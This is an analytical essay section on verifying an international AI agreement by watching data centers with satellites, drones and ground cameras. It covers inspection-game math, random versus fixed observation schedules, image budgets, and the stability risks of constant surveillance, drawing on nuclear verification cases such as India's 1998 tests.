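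Glaser and Niemeyer, writing for the German Federal Foreign Office in 2021, considered almost continuous satellite monitoring of a nuclear site difficult and perhaps impractical, even with large constellations. They cited cloud, darkness and the small number of countries that can redirect satellites at short notice. Satellite fleets have grown a great deal since then, which weakens the last objection more than the first two.

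### Aircraft, drones and cameras on the ground

A government can observe a site from much closer if the state that controls the site agrees. Satellites may pass over any country, but aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace. From an aircraft 20 km up and outside the border, the horizon is about 500 km away. But the line of sight to a site 200 km inside the country would be only 5 degrees above the ground, so hills and neighboring buildings could easily block it.

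Under the Open Skies Treaty, members consent to flights over their territory by other members, with at least 72 hours' notice and cameras limited to a resolution of 30 cm. The cameras take good pictures of buildings, but the notice gives the observed state at least three days to prepare. The arrangement also depends on political relations. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

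A drone can stay over a site for about a day before another replaces it. If a large drone costs $4,000 an hour to fly, continuous coverage of one site would cost about $35 million a year. A small drone based at the site would be far cheaper. Glaser and Niemeyer point out that mobile sensors can be harder to predict than fixed ones. High-altitude platforms, which are solar-powered aircraft or balloons about 20 km up, may eventually stay for months. A Zephyr aircraft flew for 64 days in 2022 before crashing in Arizona.

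Ground cameras are the cheapest way to watch one place without gaps. They work under clouds, and at night if the loading area is lit. But each shows only what is in front of it, and the inspector must be able to tell whether someone has moved the camera or replaced its video.

Using human inspectors makes ground monitoring much more expensive. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile factory in the other country. According to the Federal Foreign Office publication, the treaty's inspections cost about half as much as the entire budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which covered more than 900 facilities. The inspectors were looking for missile stages, which are hard to hide in a van. AI servers are smaller and far more numerous, so monitoring data centers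 this way would probably require automated equipment to be affordable.

The costs below are rough estimates, as are the figures for sharpness from aircraft and the ground.

| Platform | Usual gap | Sharpness | Cost | Consent of the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite | None in clear daylight | 15 to 50 m, perhaps 2.5 m | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more per satellite | No |
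| Low-orbit fleet without gaps | None in clear daylight | 30 to 60 cm | At least $1.6 billion a year | No |
| Images from existing fleets | Hours to days | 30 cm to 1 m | Hundreds of dollars or more per image | No |
| Aircraft under a treaty | Weeks to months | 30 cm | Tens of thousands of dollars per flight | Yes |
| Large drones in relays | None except in bad weather | About 10 cm | $35 million per site a year | Yes |
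| High-altitude platform | None for weeks, when it works | Tens of centimeters | Uncertain, because few have flown for long | Yes |
| Ground cameras | None | Centimeters, in a small area | Under $1 million per site a year | Yes, or use of land nearby |

The cheapest way to watch a site continuously therefore requires a state's consent, which the state would give only for a site it has declared. For an undeclared site, a monitor must either pay for an expensive satellite fleet or accept gaps in coverage.

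### What shorter gaps would show

A new roof stays in place, so daily images can capture it. If every image is usable, switching from daily to hourly images reveals the roof at most 23 hours sooner, or 0.4% of the 233 days that Colossus 2 took to build. Any delay in studying the images could easily cancel that gain.

Deliveries are different because a truck may be gone in two hours. The 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 H100s would fill about 250 trucks if each carried 50. Daily images would probably show some of the trucks, but not what was in them, and deliveries of ordinary servers or furniture would look the same. Continuous coverage could provide a complete count of the trucks, which would be more useful if the operator had declared how many deliveries to expect.

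Continuous watching could also show where the trucks came from. If an analyst knew that a truck had left a port with AI chips, following it might lead to an undeclared site. The gaps between images would have to be very short, since a truck traveling at 80 km an hour covers 40 km in 30 minutes and 8 km in six minutes. On a busy road, the analyst could lose it among similar trucks. The NRO says its new constellation helps track moving targets on the ground, so the United States may be developing part of this ability. But no public evidence shows that the constellation can follow one truck across a country.

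Daily images can also miss brief tests of the cooling system and changes in operation. Hourly thermal images might show whether a hall runs steadily or only for short periods, which would help distinguish a load test from regular use.

An archive of frequent images also lets analysts trace a site's history after they find it. Syria built its suspected reactor at Dair Alzour in secret, and public images from that period had a resolution of only 80 to 250 m. Pabian reports that they were still enough to date the start of construction to about late July 2001. For this kind of dating, cheap images taken every few days for years are more useful than a month of continuous video.

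### The Indian nuclear tests of 1998

Operators who learn what satellites can see may avoid detection, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests. In 1995, American satellites photographed apparent preparations for a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert. The United States confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and no test followed. By 1998, the Indian team knew more about when satellites passed and what had revealed its earlier preparations, and it arranged its work to avoid being seen. India exploded three devices on May 11, and the US government learned of the tests from the Indian prime minister's announcement.

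More frequent images might have helped, but there were other failures too. Press reports at the time said that a satellite had photographed signs of the preparations hours before the explosions, when no analyst was on duty to study them. An official review led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, criticized the assumption that India's new government would not keep its public promise to make the country a nuclear power. The review also found that agencies were collecting more images than their analysts could handle, a problem that a continuous stream of images would have made worse.

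Amateurs did no better. Pabian quotes David Sandalow, then a senior US State Department official, about a magazine that published an image of a livestock pen and claimed it showed the 1998 test site.

A data center is much harder to conceal than preparations for a single explosion. Its operator cannot hide the building each time a satellite passes, so knowing the satellite's schedule mainly helps to hide deliveries and other short activities. It is still worth varying the schedule to make those activities harder to hide.

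### Fixed or random timing

Suppose that a monitor looks every T days at fixed times and that every look is usable. An operator who knows the schedule can start right after one look and finish before the next, so the monitor misses any activity shorter than T. If the looks instead come at random moments, with an average of T days between them, an activity that lasts D days gets at least one look with probability

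1 − e^(−D/T)

If looks are completely random and average T = 3 days apart, the monitor has a 28% chance of catching a one-day delivery, whatever day the operator chooses. But random looks sometimes leave long gaps, so the average wait to see a lasting sign that appears at a random time is T, compared with T/2 for looks at fixed intervals.

A compromise is to divide the calendar into blocks of T days and take one look at a secret random moment in each. Two looks are then never more than 2T apart, and the average wait is about 0.58T. The operator's best chance is to center the activity on the boundary between two blocks. The probability of catching it is then

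1 − (1 − D/2T)²

for activities of up to 2T. The table gives the chance of catching an activity with T = 3 days.

| Activity lasts | Fixed looks, operator does not know the times | Fixed looks, operator knows the times | Completely random looks | One secret look per block, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 8% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 day | 33% | 0% | 28% | 31% |
| 2 days | 67% | 0% | 49% | 56% |
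| 3 days | 100% | 100% | 63% | 75% |
| 6 days | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Looking once at a secret time in each block is at least as good as completely random timing in every row of the table, and it finds new buildings almost as fast as a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule is better only if the operator does not know the times or the activity lasts about as long as the interval between looks.

Completely random looks lengthen the average wait to see a lasting sign, but by less where cloud is common. If every look is usable, the wait is twice as long as with fixed looks. If only 30% are usable, it is 18% longer, at 3.3T instead of 2.8T, where T is the average time between looks. But the operator can also see the clouds and may plan a delivery for an overcast week, so radar, which works through cloud, is a useful part of a random schedule even where cloud is rare.

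Satellites follow predictable orbits, many of which amateur observers publish, so they cannot pass over a site at random moments. Most optical satellites pass at similar times of day. In 2015, Pabian gave the usual window as about 10:30 to 11:30 a.m. local time, with WorldView-3 passing around 1:30 p.m. Even on randomly chosen days, these passes would not reveal an activity that always happened at night.

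The monitor can instead keep secret which passes it uses. If one suitable satellite passes each day, the operator has nearly the whole day to work unseen. If 50 pass at different hours, the operator has to assume any of them might be taking an image, even if the monitor orders only one image. A large constellation can therefore make observation unpredictable without giving analysts many more images to study.

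### Inspection games

Researchers have studied this contest since the 1960s using mathematical models called inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone with a reason to break a rule is obeying it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an early version by Melvin Dresher. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the operator, who can count the inspections already made, may break the rule in at most one period. As long as inspections and periods remain, both sides do best to act at random.

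The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the operator gains 1 by breaking the rule unnoticed, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 for obeying. If the inspector always comes in the same period, the operator breaks the rule in the other one.

Let a be the chance that the inspector comes in the first period. Breaking the rule in that period gives the operator an average gain of (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a. Waiting gives an average gain of a, because the operator can safely break the rule in the second period only if the inspector has already come. The inspector does best by making these two gains equal, so a = 1/3 and the operator's average gain is 1/3.

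The operator has this advantage only because the inspection is visible. If the operator could not tell whether the inspector had come, the inspector could choose either period with equal probability. The operator would be caught half the time, and the average gain would fall to zero. An operator can easily see inspectors at a factory gate, but usually cannot tell whether a passing satellite has taken a picture.

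Dresher's model measures only whether the inspector catches the violation. When the aim is to respond in time, the delay before detection also matters. According to *Imperfect Inspection Games*, Cyrus Derman first considered a machine that fails at an unknown time, with inspections that cost money. Harvey Diamond replaced the machine with a strategic operator, which turned the problem into a game over the time between a violation and its detection. In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty (2005) studied a sequential version, in which the players make decisions as the game goes on.

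A simple example shows why it matters what the operator can observe. An inspector always looks at the end of a 90-day period and can look once more at any earlier time. The operator starts a violation that continues until the inspector finds it, and wants it to last as long as possible. If the extra look always comes on day 45, the operator can start right after a look and continue for 45 days.

If the inspector chooses the day of the extra look at random and keeps it secret, the best strategy is to make each day up to day 57 slightly more likely than the previous one, and never to look after that. The average delay is then 90/e, or about 33 days, for any start in those 57 days, and less for a later start. But if the operator notices the extra look, random timing offers no advantage. The operator can either start at once, and be found at the extra look, or start just after it. The average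 delays of these two choices add up to 90 days, so at least one of them is 45 days or more.

Keeping past looks secret is therefore as important as timing them randomly. A monitor loses part of this advantage if it publishes each image with its date, as public databases do, but it could publish the images later.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) modeled unannounced inspections in the European Union as both a fully sequential game and a partly sequential one. The inspector's best strategy was the same in both games, but the operator's was different. If this also holds for satellites, a monitor could choose a schedule without knowing exactly how an operator makes decisions.

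Inspections can also work without catching every violation. In *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), they deter an operator who expects to gain less by breaking the rule than by obeying it. Suppose the penalty for a secret delivery is nine times the gain. A 10% chance of detection would then remove the expected gain. Completely random looks, 9.5 days apart on average, provide that chance for a one-day delivery, so looking every hour would be unnecessary.

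Deterrence depends on a credible penalty and a limited gain from cheating. A government that expects only a diplomatic protest may hardly care about being caught, and one that believes superintelligence would give it lasting dominance may accept a 90% risk of detection. The inspection models also assume that an inspector recognizes a violation on seeing it, but a satellite image may show only a truck at a loading dock, which is not in itself a violation.

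### Three ways to spend 1,000 images

A monitor with a fixed budget has to decide which sites to watch more closely. Suppose it follows 100 sites, 90 under construction and 10 finished, and can order 1,000 images a month. The images would cost $375,000 at $375 each, the lowest price for a small order. The example also assumes that every image is usable, which in practice would require radar for some of them, and that an operator cannot tell which satellite passes the monitor uses.

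The first schedule photographs every site every three days at a fixed time. The second photographs one finished site hourly, which uses 720 of the 1,000 images, and the other 99 sites at fixed times about every 11 days. The third photographs each construction site every 10 days and each finished site at random times, averaging once a day. That leaves 430 images, enough for five three-day periods of hourly images and 70 more to follow up anything suspicious.

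| | Same for all | One site hourly | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait to see a new roof | 3 days | 11 days | 10 days |
| Chance of catching a one-day delivery at a finished site, if the operator knows any fixed times | 0% | 10% | 63% |
| The same for a six-hour delivery | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| Three-day hourly watches available elsewhere | None | None | Five |

The 10% in the second column is an average, because the monitor would catch every delivery at the watched site and none at the other nine. The hourly schedule would be reasonable if the monitor already had strong evidence against that site. Otherwise the mixed schedule is better. It finds a new roof up to a week later than the first schedule, but even in the fast case considered earlier, with a 120-day warning window, 23 days remained for detection.

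The result depends on every image being usable. If only 30% were, the mixed schedule's chance of catching a one-day delivery would fall from 63% to 26%. Spending more on radar or thermal images might then be better than ordering more photographs.

The short watches could also support inspections. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest satellite monitoring just before inspectors arrive at a nuclear site, to check that no large trucks enter or leave. At a data center, three days of hourly images could make it harder to remove thousands of servers after inspectors announced their visit. A truck loaded in under an hour could still escape notice, so inspectors might also ask to put a camera at the gate.

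### Would constant watching make conflict less likely?

Sandalow, whom Pabian quotes, credited satellites with providing "an important element of stability" between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each side could count many of the other's missiles, so it did not have to assume the worst. Frequent images of data centers might have a similar effect. A government that last saw a rival's site 10 days ago can imagine that much has changed since, so it has more reason to act on a rumor than one with an image from this morning.

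But the same images can help an attacker. CSIS warns that China's geostationary satellites could help locate American and allied forces for a first strike, even though the satellites would be easy targets in a war. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also links persistent surveillance to precision targeting by long-range weapons. American officials describe tracking moving targets as part of a system for both sensing and targeting.

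Constant satellite coverage would help an attacker less against data centers than against ships or mobile missiles, because buildings do not move. An attacker needs a building's coordinates only once and can get them from an old commercial image. Constant coverage would add smaller advantages, such as showing which halls were running, when few people were on site, and whether an attack had succeeded. This could make a limited strike more tempting to a state already considering sabotage, but it would rarely enable an attack that was otherwise impossible.

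The greater danger may be that a fleet able to watch every data center without gaps could also watch the roads where nuclear states move their missile launchers. A state that relied on those launchers to survive a first strike might feel less secure, even if the fleet's owner had built it only to verify an AI agreement. In a crisis, that state might disperse its weapons or attack the satellites. Ground cameras at declared data centers would not create this problem.

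Past arms control treaties limited what satellites needed to see. Under START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile missile garages and display the launchers. The observer could then count the launchers without following them all year. States could adapt this to AI by agreeing that an operator would leave a loading area uncovered for a few days or keep a hall's cooling equipment in view.

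Constant watching can also cause false alarms. Sandalow warned that misread images could raise tensions between states, and a continuous stream contains many more ordinary events that someone might misread. For example, a late-night convoy could be carrying chips or replacement air conditioners. If coverage stopped because of a technical fault, a government accustomed to seeing the site every hour might suspect an attack on its satellites. States could reduce both risks by sharing images and agreeing on whom to call about a gap or an unexplained event.
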